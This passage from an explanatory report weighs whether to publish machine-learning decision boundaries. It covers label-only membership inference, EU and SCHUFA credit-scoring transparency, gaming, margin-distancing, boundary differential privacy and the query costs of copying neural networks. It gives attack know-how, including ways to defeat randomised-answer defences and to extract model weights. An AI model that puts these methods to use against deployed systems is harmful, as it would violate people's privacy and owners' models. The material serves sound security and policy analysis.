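Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security, but by their own figures the conflict seems minor in this case. Using a defended model reduces the worst error rate from 58.16% to 36.41%, a far larger reduction than secrecy provides. Secrecy also helps only if the owner sometimes uses an undefended model, which few owners of a security system would want to do. The game also assumes that every input is an attack. On ordinary pictures, the undefended models were 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate, so an owner who faces few attacks has a much stronger reason to use an undefended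 model than the game suggests.

The results also have little bearing on publishing a boundary, which reveals far more than whether a model is defended. An attacker who had the boundary wouldn't need a surrogate.

### Finding out who was in the training data

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A successful attack can seriously violate someone's privacy. If a hospital trained a classifier only on patients with a certain disease, for example, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person has the disease.

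Earlier attacks relied on confidence scores, because models are often more confident about examples they have already seen. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, showed that hiding the scores doesn't prevent such attacks, because an attacker can use distance to the boundary instead. In the two-feature spam filter, the emails at (2, 2) and (3, 3) score 1 and 4 points above the threshold and lie 0.45 and 1.79 from the boundary. In any two-class linear model, distance is proportional to the score's gap from the threshold, so it ranks inputs in the same order as confidence. In a deep network, the relationship is looser but still useful to an attacker.

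The attacker takes a picture whose correct label they know and uses HopSkipJump to find the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel it. If the change is larger than a chosen threshold, they guess that the picture was in the training data. To set the threshold, they can measure the size of the change needed to alter the classifier's label for images of random pixels, which were certainly not in the training data.

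Li and Zhang tested this on small image networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs and faces, with six training sets of different sizes for each. For a network trained on only 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, the average distance was 1.08 for training pictures and 0.11 for others. Part of this gap arises because the attack assigns a distance of zero to any picture the classifier already gets wrong, and a network trained on 100 pictures gets most new ones wrong.

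The attack also worked when the classifier was better. Li and Zhang measured success by AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen training picture is farther from the boundary than a randomly chosen picture that wasn't in the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. For a network trained on 1,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, boundary distance gave 0.875, compared with 0.705 for the simplest label-only method, which guesses that every correctly classified picture was in the training data.

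Rough distance estimates were often good enough. For the networks with the smallest training sets, 131 queries per picture gave an AUC of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100, and the results stopped improving after about 2,500 queries.

In a separate test, Li and Zhang used random noise to estimate a minimum distance from each picture to the boundary. The average distance was larger for training pictures in 23 of the 24 networks, but the gap was often small for networks with more training data. Even the largest CIFAR-10 training set had only 3,000 pictures, instead of the usual 50,000. The networks had probably memorised their training pictures unusually well, so the attack would be less accurate on most classifiers in real use.

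### Defences against membership inference

MemGuard, a defence that adds carefully chosen noise to the confidence scores, stopped attacks that used the scores but had no effect on those that used labels. For the network trained on 1,500 pictures, the AUC was:

| Attack | No defence | MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 0.866 | 0.515 |
| Correct label means member | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| Surrogate trained on the target's labels | 0.750 | 0.750 |
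| Distance to the boundary | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The surrogate attack rests on the assumption that a copy of the classifier will treat the original's training pictures differently from other pictures, as the original classifier does. The attack is hard to notice because the attacker never has to query the original about the picture they are interested in.

Two defences, strong regularisation and training with differential privacy, reduced label-only attacks but also made the classifier substantially less accurate. Strong regularisation penalises large weights during training, which discourages the network from memorising examples. Training on altered copies of each picture reduced overfitting but not the leak, perhaps because the network memorised the copies too.

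An attack with a high AUC can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people were in the training data, and an attack correctly flags 80% of them but wrongly flags 20% of the others. It flags 80 members and 1,980 non-members, so only about 4% of those flagged were in the data. To be confident about any one person, an attacker needs a method that rarely flags non-members. *OSLO* (2024), which proposes a one-shot attack, notes that earlier label-only methods tended to identify few members at a low rate of false alarms and typically needed many queries.

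Errors in measuring the distance may partly explain this. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), which developed a similar attack at about the same time as Li and Zhang, reported that HopSkipJump closely approximates stronger white-box attacks. But *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) found that the usual version missed the shortest distance for more than half of the pictures, because the result depended heavily on the random starting image. The improved version searches towards every other class first, then concentrates on the closest, and also compares each picture's distance with those of neighbouring points. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it outperformed earlier label-only attacks, especially at low false-alarm rates.

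With a published boundary, an attacker could make these more careful measurements without querying the model. Testing 10,000 people at 2,500 queries each would otherwise take 25 million queries, which would cost $2,500 at Amazon's 2016 price, and the owner might notice. Training with differential privacy would still help, because it limits how much any one person's record affects the boundary.

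## Credit scoring: how much of the rule to disclose

In the European Union, people who fail an automated credit check have a right to an explanation, so a company that scores their credit can't keep its rule completely secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union didn't require such companies to disclose the formula, but the kind of explanation it suggested can reveal points on the decision boundary.

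### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to give a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her credit as insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. This information suggested that her credit was very good, which didn't fit the refusal. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy entitled it to disclose nothing more.

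An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the company had explained enough. CK challenged this in Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert said it should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

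The formula and the intervals together make up the whole rule, so anyone who received them could have copied the score. The administrative court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required disclosing both.

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data. The main purpose is to let people contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must therefore be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. However, a company must explain its system even if it is complex.

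The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK to what extent a change in the personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, so a company that keeps its formula secret may still reveal it to anyone who collects enough explanations. The Court didn't require the company to describe the smallest change that would have helped, so a company could give a rounded figure, which would reveal less.

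A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a country can't decide this in advance, because the balance depends on the case.

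### From OpenSCHUFA to a published score

In early 2018, two German non-profit organisations launched OpenSCHUFA, a project to reverse-engineer the scoring method of SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people by its own count. One of the organisations, Open Knowledge Foundation Germany (2018), reported that the project generated 100,000 requests for personal data in ten months. More than 30,000 of these went to SCHUFA, and over 3,000 people donated the reports they received.

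Data journalists at two German news organisations analysed about 2,000 of the reports. AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* says they found that some people had poor ratings even though SCHUFA held no negative information about them, and that in one case two versions of the score differed by up to 10%. The Columbia Journalism Review adds that scores tended to be higher for older people, women and people who moved house less often. The journalists found these patterns in the results but did not recover the formula.

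The kind of reports available may have been a bigger obstacle than their number. The old score used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?* If it had been a weighted sum of 250 known quantities, 251 suitable reports would have been enough to solve for the weights. But the volunteers couldn't choose their inputs, unlike someone querying an online classifier. SCHUFA also produced different scores for different industries and had used four versions of its method since 1997, so the reports didn't all come from the same rule.

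In March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a score that people can calculate themselves (Fiedler 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). SCHUFA awards points for twelve criteria and adds them up to give a score between 100 and 999. According to SCHUFA, people get no points for the age of their oldest credit card if they have had it for less than six months, and 81 points if they have had it for at least 15 years. Companies see the same score as consumers. In *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, SCHUFA said about 25% of companies had switched from its older industry scores, and it expected about half of all its customers to be using the new score by the end of 2026.

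Publishing the points reveals how SCHUFA calculates the score, but not which applicants a bank will accept. Each bank can choose its own cut-off and consider other data. If a bank relied on the score alone, someone who could submit test applications would need only ten to find the cut-off among the 900 possible scores. A competitor could copy the formula even more easily, but would still need data on millions of people to use it.

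Publication did not make the score easy to understand, which supports the Court's view that a formula is not an explanation. In *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, describes complaints that its members received between March and May 2026. Some people's ratings fell when the system changed, although their finances had stayed the same, and they couldn't find out why. One person with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts felt harmed by a score of 695. Others felt they had to avoid switching to a cheaper bank or phone provider to protect their scores. vzbv selected particularly striking cases, so they don't show how common these problems are.

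### Fooling the rule and becoming a better borrower

The usual argument against publishing a credit rule is that applicants will game it. Suppose a lender accepts anyone with at least €1,000 in the bank on the day they apply. Of 1,000 applicants, 600 have that much, and 5% of them would fail to repay a loan, compared with 20% of the other 400. After the lender publishes the rule, 100 of those 400 borrow the money from a friend for a day. The lender now accepts 700 people, of whom 50 fail to repay, so the default rate among its customers rises from 5% to 7.1%.

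But if those 100 people had built up real savings and become as reliable as the first 600, the default rate would have stayed at 5%, and the lender would have gained 100 customers. The bank balance is the same in both cases, so the lender can't tell from the balance alone which one happened.

*Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) defines gaming as socially undesirable behaviour that gets people favourable decisions they don't deserve. This definition excludes using the rule to become a better candidate or to avoid an unjustified refusal.

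The complaints about SCHUFA show why it can be hard to decide which changes count. Someone who stays with an expensive phone provider to protect their score hasn't deceived anyone, but hasn't become a better borrower either. If they were already reliable, the lender loses nothing and the borrower pays more for their phone. If many unreliable borrowers did the same, a long-standing contract would become a less useful sign of reliability.

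Publishing a criterion creates little risk of gaming if applicants can't easily fake meeting it. Applicants can't make a credit card older except by waiting, and the bank's records show when it issued the card. Bank balances are easier to manipulate, but the lender could use the average over a year instead of the balance on one day. Gaming is a more serious threat when applicants report a feature themselves, the lender can't check it, and changing it is easier than becoming more creditworthy.

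### When secrecy serves the company

Cofone and Strandburg accept that gaming wastes applicants' time and effort, and that it leads lenders either to make worse decisions or to pay for more checks. Disclosing trade secrets can also discourage innovation if competitors benefit from work they haven't paid for, although they may use the same information to develop something better.

But Cofone and Strandburg argue that companies have their own reasons to exaggerate the drawbacks of disclosure. They treat a company that makes decisions about people as partly an agent of the public, but one whose interests may differ from the public's. Secrecy can protect a useful rule from gaming, but it can also hide a rule that is inaccurate or biased, and outsiders can't tell which kind of rule it is from the company's claim alone. Cofone and Strandburg therefore argue that regulators should treat claims about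 gaming and trade secrets as open to challenge, and that disclosure may be worthwhile even when a claim has some merit.

One proposal is to use a rule's errors to decide when a company should have to justify its secrecy. For example, a lender might wrongly refuse 5% of reliable borrowers in one group and 20% in another. A difference like this would create a rebuttable presumption that the lender must disclose more. So would a large imbalance between wrongly accepting people and wrongly refusing them. Regulators can measure both without publishing the rule.

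Cofone and Strandburg also want companies to disclose different things to different audiences. A lender could publish its error rates and give its code only to a regulator, so that the public could judge the quality of its decisions without competitors getting the model. This resembles the Court's procedure for trade secrets, in which the authority may see more than the applicant.

Publishing a rule doesn't necessarily make it less accurate, either. Cofone and Strandburg cite two studies (Ghalme et al., 2021; Wang et al., 2022) which found that transparency can improve accuracy even when people respond strategically. One reason is that a lender who publishes a rule can design it around applicants' likely responses. If the rule is secret, applicants act on guesses, which are harder to predict. The lender in the earlier example could expect one-day loans between friends and choose a better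 criterion before publishing.

### Lessons from computer security

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) compares arguments for secrecy in AI with an older debate in computer security. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military communication system should remain secure even if the enemy steals it. Security researchers came to a similar view about software. Hall and colleagues agree that hiding a system can make it harder to attack, but they see a danger in using secrecy as the main protection, because the owner may feel safe while serious flaws remain. In a longer version of the paper, they argue that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, and that hiding the system doesn't stop someone from finding it.

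Openness also lets more people look for mistakes. Many software companies now pay outsiders to report flaws, and researchers commonly tell the company first and publish after it has had time to fix the problem. Hall and colleagues recommend thinking about what to tell whom, and don't argue that owners must disclose every detail.

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't fully carry over to credit scoring. A cipher can be public because its users keep a separate key secret and can change it if it leaks, but a credit rule has no key. The closest equivalent is evidence that applicants can't forge, such as a bank's record of when it issued a card. A lender with such evidence can publish its rule and still make good decisions. If it relies on unchecked statements instead, keeping the rule secret hides that flaw without fixing it. But reliable evidence doesn't stop a competitor from copying a published rule,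 so the principle is a better answer to the argument that applicants will game the rule than to the argument that the rule is a trade secret.

### Margin-distancing: withholding examples near the boundary

A lender could try to explain its rule without revealing the exact boundary. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation*, consider a lender that publishes anonymised profiles of past applicants together with its decisions. Their method removes the profiles closest to the boundary. The remaining examples show roughly what the lender looks for, but leave borderline applicants unsure whether a small false change to their profile would help.

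Suppose the lender accepts scores of 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, and applicants know only that there is a single threshold. The closest published examples are a refusal at 0.45 and an acceptance at 0.55, so the threshold could be anywhere between them. An applicant at 0.48 can exaggerate their score to 0.53, which helps only if the threshold is between those two scores. The probability of that is 0.05/0.10, or 50%. If the closest examples were at 0.3 and 0.7, the probability would be 0.05/0.40, or 12.5%, and the applicant might decide that cheating wasn't worth the risk.

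Yan and Zhang turn this into a formal goal. The applicant knows what type of rule the lender uses and considers every rule h of that type that fits the published examples. For a false change from x to x′, the applicant's expected gain is

π(x, x′) = Pr[h(x′) = accept] − Pr[h(x) = accept]

where the probabilities are taken over the rules that fit. Applicants can change their features by a distance of less than r, and they cheat only if the gain is above a threshold κ. Boundary certainty is the largest value of π for any change within that distance that really would turn a refusal into an acceptance. The lender publishes only examples whose scores are more than α from the boundary, and looks for the smallest α that keeps boundary certainty at or below κ.

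In the one-score example, if the lender has past applicants at every score, the nearest published examples on either side of the boundary are 2α apart and boundary certainty is r/(2α). With r = 0.05 and κ = 0.2, the lender needs an α of 0.125. It can then publish examples below 0.375 and above 0.625.

Yan and Zhang's main theorem covers linear rules with d features whose boundary passes through the origin. It assumes that applicants' profiles cover the whole surface of a sphere of radius 1 and that applicants initially consider all such rules equally likely. Let ψ = 2 arcsin(r/2) and φ = arcsin α. Boundary certainty is then

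∫₀^(ψ/2) F(θ) dθ / ∫₀^φ F(θ) dθ, where F(θ) = (1 − cos²φ/cos²θ)^(d/2 − 1)

if ψ is at most 2φ, and 1 otherwise. With two features, F is always 1 and the formula reduces to ψ/2φ. Yan and Zhang proved that boundary certainty never rises as α increases, so the lender can find the right α by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

The formula also shows that the method can become very costly with more features. The table applies it to r = 0.1 and κ = 0.2, and assumes that the lender's examples are spread evenly over the sphere:

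| Features | Boundary certainty at α = 0.25 | α needed | Share of examples the lender can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 84% |
| 30 | 0.71 | 0.74 | Fewer than 2 in a million |

With 30 features, almost all points on a sphere are close to any boundary through its centre, so the lender has to withhold nearly everything. Real applicants aren't spread evenly over a sphere, and results on real credit data were more encouraging.

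For a linear model of credit-card default, Yan and Zhang removed between 0% and 75% of the examples, starting with those closest to the boundary. Boundary certainty generally fell, and the first few removals accounted for most of the drop. But it didn't fall steadily, so the halving method sometimes withheld far more examples than necessary. With r = 0.2, the excess averaged 11 percentage points and reached 55 in the worst case.

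For small neural networks trained on another credit dataset, boundary certainty for the worst cases stayed very high if applicants knew the lender's training settings and had to guess only the random starting weights. If they didn't know the settings, it fell as the lender withheld more examples. Yan and Zhang consider it implausible that applicants would know the exact settings, but a lender that counts on this is relying on obscurity, which Kerckhoffs warned against.

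They also proved that the method can fail for some linear rules. If the profiles don't cover the sphere, or if applicants consider some rules more likely than others, withholding more examples can increase boundary certainty. This can happen because most of the newly possible rules agree with the true one about the applicant in question. For one family of rules whose boundaries don't all pass through the origin, boundary certainty never falls below one third, however many examples the lender withholds.

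The method also assumes that applicants learn only from the published examples, but they also learn from each real decision which side of the boundary they are on. Borderline applicants who compared their results could narrow down the threshold again. Yan and Zhang treat every strategic change as gaming, so their method hides the boundary equally from someone planning to lie and someone who wants to know how much debt to pay off.

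Honest applicants close to the boundary lose the most, because they no longer see the examples most like themselves. Yan and Zhang found that this affected some groups more than others. Margin-distancing also rules out counterfactual explanations, because one that gives an exact boundary point can raise boundary certainty to 1. A lender in the EU would therefore struggle to use the method while giving the kind of explanation the Court suggested for CK.

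Publishing the exact boundary would defeat the method, however many examples the lender withheld. Applicants would know the decision for every possible application, so they could be certain which false changes would work.

### Boundary differential privacy: randomising answers near the boundary

Margin-distancing, which Yan and Zhang meant to stop applicants from gaming a model, limits what a lender publishes but doesn't stop someone from sending queries to an online classifier. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) aimed to stop people from copying a model, and proposed protecting the boundary by sometimes giving wrong answers to queries near it.

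The owner chooses a distance Δ, and every input closer than Δ to the boundary belongs to a sensitive zone. Take any two inputs in this zone with true labels y₁ and y₂, and let A(y₁) and A(y₂) be the labels that the service returns. The service satisfies ε-boundary differential privacy if

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[y₁ = y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] / Pr[y₁ ≠ y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] ≤ e^ε

When ε is close to zero, both limits are close to 1, so the two answers reveal almost nothing about whether the true labels match. An attacker who tries to find the boundary by looking for two nearby inputs with different labels therefore can't trust the answers.

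For each new query, the service works out the true label and then checks whether the input is in the zone. It does this by moving each feature up and down by Δ, one at a time, and seeing whether the label changes. With 30 features, this takes up to 60 extra predictions. If no label changes, the service returns the true answer. Otherwise, it returns the true label with probability

p = 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

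and the opposite label with probability 1 − p. The service stores the answer and returns it again if anyone repeats the query, so an attacker can't average many answers to the same question.

To derive the formula from the definition, suppose the service returns the same label for two inputs. If the true labels match, the returned labels are either both correct or both wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². If the true labels differ, exactly one returned label is wrong, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Setting the ratio of the first probability to the second equal to e^ε and solving for p gives the formula. This assumes that the attacker had no reason beforehand to expect the true labels to match.

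With ε = 0.01, p is 53.5%, so answers in the zone are only slightly better than coin tosses. With ε = 0.64, p is 77.8%.

#### Tests on linear models and neural networks

Zheng and colleagues tested the defence on logistic regressions and small neural networks that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous and people's incomes as above or below $50,000. An attacker searched along lines between differently labelled inputs and trained a copy on up to 20,000 answers. The defence reduced the copies' fidelity near the boundary by up to 12 percentage points when all features were scaled to between −1 and 1, Δ was 1/8 and ε was 0.01.

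Copies made under boundary differential privacy were 5 to 7 points less faithful near the boundary than copies made when answers were flipped at random everywhere, when both methods reduced overall fidelity by the same amount. The width of the zone affected fidelity more than ε did. Widening it from 1/64 to 1/8 reduced fidelity by up to 12 points for the linear models and 10 for the neural networks, while lowering ε from 0.64 to 0.01 reduced it by at most 4.

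A journal version, *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, by Zheng, Ye and colleagues, appeared in 2022 and extended the method to classifiers with more than two classes. In the sensitive zone, such a classifier returns either the true class or the class on the other side of the nearest boundary. The researchers also tested it on convolutional networks, against an attacker who queried ordinary photographs:

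| Target | How the attacker chose queries | Reduction in the copy's fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Multiclass neural networks, survey and census data | Searching along lines | 5 to 6 points |
| MNIST digits network | At random | 1.5 points |
| MNIST digits network | Near the boundary | 4 points |
| CIFAR-10 photograph network | At random | 1.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 photograph network | Near the boundary | 2.7 points |

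The reductions for the two image networks are too small to matter to many model thieves. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the test for sensitive inputs may be unreliable with thousands of features, because changing one pixel at a time can miss a nearby boundary.

The guarantee also limits only what two answers reveal, so it doesn't support Zheng and colleagues' claim that an attacker can't locate the boundary within the zone however many queries they send. An attacker can send many slightly different inputs from the same small area, and each gets a fresh random answer. With ε = 0.01, a majority vote over about 1,100 of these answers identifies the true label there with 99% confidence.

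The edges of the zone may reveal the boundary with even fewer queries. Neighbouring inputs outside the zone all get the same answer, while ten neighbouring inputs inside it would all match only about once in 400 tries, so an attacker can easily tell where the random answers begin. If the boundary is flat, it lies exactly halfway between the two edges. Zheng and colleagues didn't test either of these attacks.

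The 2022 version includes an alternative with no fixed zone, and therefore no edges. It multiplies ε in the formula by the input's distance from the boundary divided by Δ, so the randomness fades gradually with distance. This reduced the fidelity of copies of the logistic regressions by a further 4 points, but it also gives wrong answers to people far from the boundary. With the ε of 0.16 used in those tests, an input at a distance of 4Δ still gets the wrong label 22% of the time.

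#### What honest applicants pay

Zheng and colleagues call the loss of accuracy moderate. Most of the models trained on tabular data still gave their true answers to more than 80% of ordinary queries, and the image networks did so for more than 90%. They argue that the exchange favours the owner. In one test, an attacker needed 15,000 queries to raise a copy's fidelity from 90% to 97%, and the defence cancelled that gain while changing only 11% of ordinary answers.

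This may be acceptable for a service that labels photographs, but it would be hard to defend in lending. If 200 of a lender's 1,000 applicants were in the zone, an ε of 0.01 would give about 93 of them the wrong decision. Some would be reliable borrowers whom the lender's rule would have accepted. Because the service stores its answers, applying again with the same details wouldn't help them. The Court requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied, so a lender in the EU would presumably have to tell refused applicants that it might have reversed their results at random.

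If the exact boundary were public, errors in the service's answers would not prevent anyone from copying the classifier, because a copier could use the boundary and ignore the answers. The errors would harm only the applicants whose decisions still came from the service.

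## How model size changes the cost of copying

A neural network can grow by adding inputs, neurons in each layer, or layers. All three make the network harder to copy exactly, but by very different amounts. The total number of parameters, the figure people usually quote, matters mainly because it sets a minimum number of queries.

### The minimum number of queries

Suppose an attacker sends q queries to a classifier with K classes and sees only hard labels. There are at most K^q possible series of answers, and the attacker can't tell apart two models that give the same series. A model with P independent parameters of b bits each has 2^(Pb) possible versions. To be sure of identifying the right one, the attacker therefore needs

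q ≥ P·b / log₂ K

Attacks on linear classifiers come close to this minimum. In the two-feature example, the attacker wanted two numbers accurate to one part in a million, or about 20 bits each. With two classes, the minimum is 40 queries, which is what the two binary searches used. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' attack on a linear model with 64 features was also close to its minimum.

Attacks on neural networks use far more queries than the theoretical minimum. That minimum is about 9 million queries for the CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and colleagues attacked, which has ten classes and 935,370 parameters of 32 bits each. For the MNIST network with four hidden layers and 13,546 parameters, the minimum is about 130,000, but Ito and colleagues used 5.3 billion, around 41,000 times as many.

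A small part of this gap arises because a label carries the full log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, only if all ten classes are equally likely. A binary search between two classes yields at most one bit per query, which raises the minimum for the MNIST network to about 430,000 queries. Most of the rest comes from repeated measurement. The attackers measured two directions at each of 20,000 dual points, with 784 numbers per direction, so they used about 31 million numbers to work out 13,546 parameters.

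The counting argument doesn't rule out an attack that needs thousands of times fewer queries, and Ito and colleagues name more efficient collection of dual points as an important aim for future work. An owner therefore shouldn't rely on today's query counts as lasting protection. The minimum is no great obstacle either, since 9 million queries would cost $900 at Amazon's 2016 price.

### Parameters that don't count

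The bound assumes that every change to a parameter produces a different classifier. If some parameters are redundant, the assumption is false and the true minimum is lower.

The exact symmetries of a ReLU network only slightly reduce the information needed to copy it. In the CIFAR-10 network, the 832 free multipliers and 66 free choices in the logits remove about 900 parameters, or 0.1% of the total. The order of the neurons within each layer accounts for only a few thousand bits out of 30 million.

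Unused parts of the network can matter more. If a neuron in the first layer never switches on, its 3,072 incoming weights, its bias and its 256 outgoing weights have no effect on any answer. If a pixel is black in every picture customers send, its 256 weights don't affect any answer customers see, although they still matter for functional equivalence.

The last few bits of a weight also rarely change a label. If eight bits per weight were enough to reproduce nearly all the labels, the minimum for the CIFAR-10 network would fall from 9 million queries to 2.3 million.

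An attacker who only wants similar behaviour needs far fewer labels than the bound implies. Oliynyk and colleagues used 45,000 hard labels to imitate a network of about 21 million parameters. Those labels carried at most 150,000 bits, or about one bit for every 140 parameters, so they couldn't have determined the weights. Most of the information the surrogate needed came from the attacker's own pictures and from the surrogate's earlier training on other photographs.

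### More inputs make each measurement dearer

The number of queries an attacker needs for each dual point depends mainly on the network's number of inputs. The attacker measures the direction of a boundary piece one input at a time, so the two pieces at a bend take 2(d − 1) searches for a network with d inputs. In Ito and colleagues' experiments on networks with 784 inputs, each dual point took about 265,000 queries, whether the network had four hidden layers or six.

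Chen and colleagues attacked an MNIST network with only 64 inputs. They used about 300,000 dual points and 1.8 billion queries for its second layer, or roughly 6,000 queries per point. The other group's network had 12 times as many inputs and took 44 times as many queries per point. The two groups may have measured to different precision, so this comparison isn't a clean test of how queries per point grow with the number of inputs, but like the procedure itself, it suggests a large effect.

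A standard 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values. At 20 queries per search, one dual point for a network that takes such images as input would require about 6 million queries.

An attacker may be able to avoid much of this work. In a fully connected network, the direction of every boundary piece is a combination of the first layer's weight vectors. An attacker who already knows the weights of a 16-neuron first layer could therefore measure a direction with 15 searches instead of 783. Ito and colleagues collected all their dual points before recovering any layer, so they couldn't use this method. It would save fewer searches in a network with a wide first layer, and none of these experiments tested it.

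More inputs also increase the parameter count without adding neurons. If the owner of the CIFAR-10 network doubled the height and width of its input images, the network would have 3.3 million parameters instead of 935,370. Each direction would take four times as many searches, but there would still be only 832 hidden neurons to find.

### More neurons per layer mean more grouping

The attacker needs dual points for each neuron, so a wider network requires more points. If all the neurons switched about equally often, the number of dual points would grow only slightly faster than the number of neurons. The attacker would need about 45 points per neuron to find the signs, regardless of the network's width.

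Computing time grows faster. Carlini and colleagues' method of grouping n dual points takes time proportional to n²d³, where d is now the number of inputs to the layer under attack. The newer method takes time proportional to nd³ on average. If every layer doubles in width and the attacker collects twice as many points, grouping in a deeper layer takes 32 times as long with the older method and 16 times as long with the newer one.

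On the CIFAR-10 network, Chen and colleagues recovered the first layer's signatures from 100,000 dual points in 6.4 hours. They estimate that the older method would have taken about 826,000 hours, or 94 years. A better algorithm thus greatly reduced a computing time that had looked like strong protection for large networks.

Jagielski and colleagues proved that some specially constructed networks become exponentially harder to copy as they get wider. These networks output zero except in one tiny region of the input space. If each input feature can take 256 values, every three extra hidden units multiply the number of queries needed to find that region by 256. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, though an owner could build one on purpose.

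Width can even help the attacker a little, because missing one persistent neuron causes smaller errors in a wider network.

### More layers make some neurons very hard to find

Depth hinders the search for dual points most, because the rarest switches become exponentially less likely in deeper layers. Ito and colleagues found this in 20-layer networks.

In the complete attacks on smaller networks, going from four hidden layers of 16 neurons to six added 544 parameters, or 4%, but the number of queries rose about 20-fold, in line with the number of dual points.

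However, Ito and colleagues chose how many points to collect, so the factor of 20 is not a measured minimum and may not hold for every two layers added. They had first tried 20,000 points on the six-layer networks and did not find all 16 neurons in every layer. Some of the missing neurons were dead, and more points would not have helped find those.

After collecting the dual points, the attackers also needed more extra queries for deeper layers. In the six-layer Fashion-MNIST network, they needed about 140,000 for the first layer and 13 million for the sixth. Both numbers were still a tiny share of the total.

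Errors also get larger in deeper layers. In the 64-input network, the largest error in any recovered parameter was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the first layer, 4 × 10⁻¹³ in the second and 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ among the 26 neurons recovered in the third. The error grew nearly 300-fold from the first layer to the third, even though Chen and colleagues supplied the true weights of the earlier layers each time. In a complete attack, errors from the earlier layers would add to these.

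More precise arithmetic can compensate for this. Carlini and colleagues point out that using k times as many bits reduces rounding errors exponentially, while the time for each calculation grows only with k². But an attacker who relies on queries can't make the owner's service calculate more precisely.

### Which costs would remain after publication

None of these researchers started from a published boundary, so what publication would save is an inference from the costs of their attacks.

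With an exact and complete description of the boundary, an attacker would not need to search for dual points or use queries to measure directions, which together took over 99.8% of all queries in the complete attacks. The exponential search for rare neurons would also be unnecessary. A neuron that switches on one input in a billion still bends the boundary if the boundary passes through the place where it switches, so the attacker could look up that bend without waiting for a random input to land near it.

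After publication, the work left in copying the four-layer MNIST network would be to find its signatures and signs, which took Ito and colleagues just over two minutes. Publication could therefore replace two months of queries, at 1,000 a second, with a few minutes of computing.

For the six-layer MNIST network, finding the signatures took 66 minutes, 41 of them on the fourth layer. The next three layers took seven minutes together. The time for this step evidently depends on how difficult each particular layer is and doesn't rise steadily with depth.

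Chen and colleagues' work on the CIFAR-10 network gives the best idea of the work that would remain in copying a larger model, because they calculated the directions of the boundary pieces from the weights instead of measuring them with queries. They took 10.5 hours in total to recover the signatures of the first layer and of 238 of the 256 neurons in the second. These two layers contain 91% of the parameters. The attacker would still have to find the signs and recover the remaining layers.

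An attacker would still have to group the bends by neuron, because a published boundary doesn't show which neuron caused each one. The computation this takes grows polynomially with the size of the network, so it would delay an attacker but not stop them. Numerical error would also remain, though an attacker with exact equations could calculate to as many digits as they liked. The owner could limit the copy's precision by rounding the published numbers.

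The attacker would also still need cross-layer extraction for any persistent neuron that leaves no bend in the boundary.

How hard the model is to copy depends on how the owner publishes the boundary. If the owner releases a sealed program that runs on the user's own computer and returns only labels, the attacker has unlimited free queries but still has to search for bends in the boundary. At a million queries a second, the 5.3 billion queries for the four-layer network would take an hour and a half, and the 106 billion for the six-layer one would take 29 hours. For a much deeper network, the search for rare neurons could still take too long.

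### Why a large boundary is hard to write down

The owner would have to publish every flat piece of the boundary to remove the search completely. The number of pieces depends on how many cells the network divides the input space into. Researchers usually call these cells linear regions, but Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that papers define the term inconsistently.

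Stargalla and colleagues proved that even counting the cells is NP-hard for networks with just one hidden layer. It is also #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating the number well is hard. Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, call listing the cells prohibitive and estimate their number by sampling patterns of which neurons are on and off.

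#### Growth with depth and width

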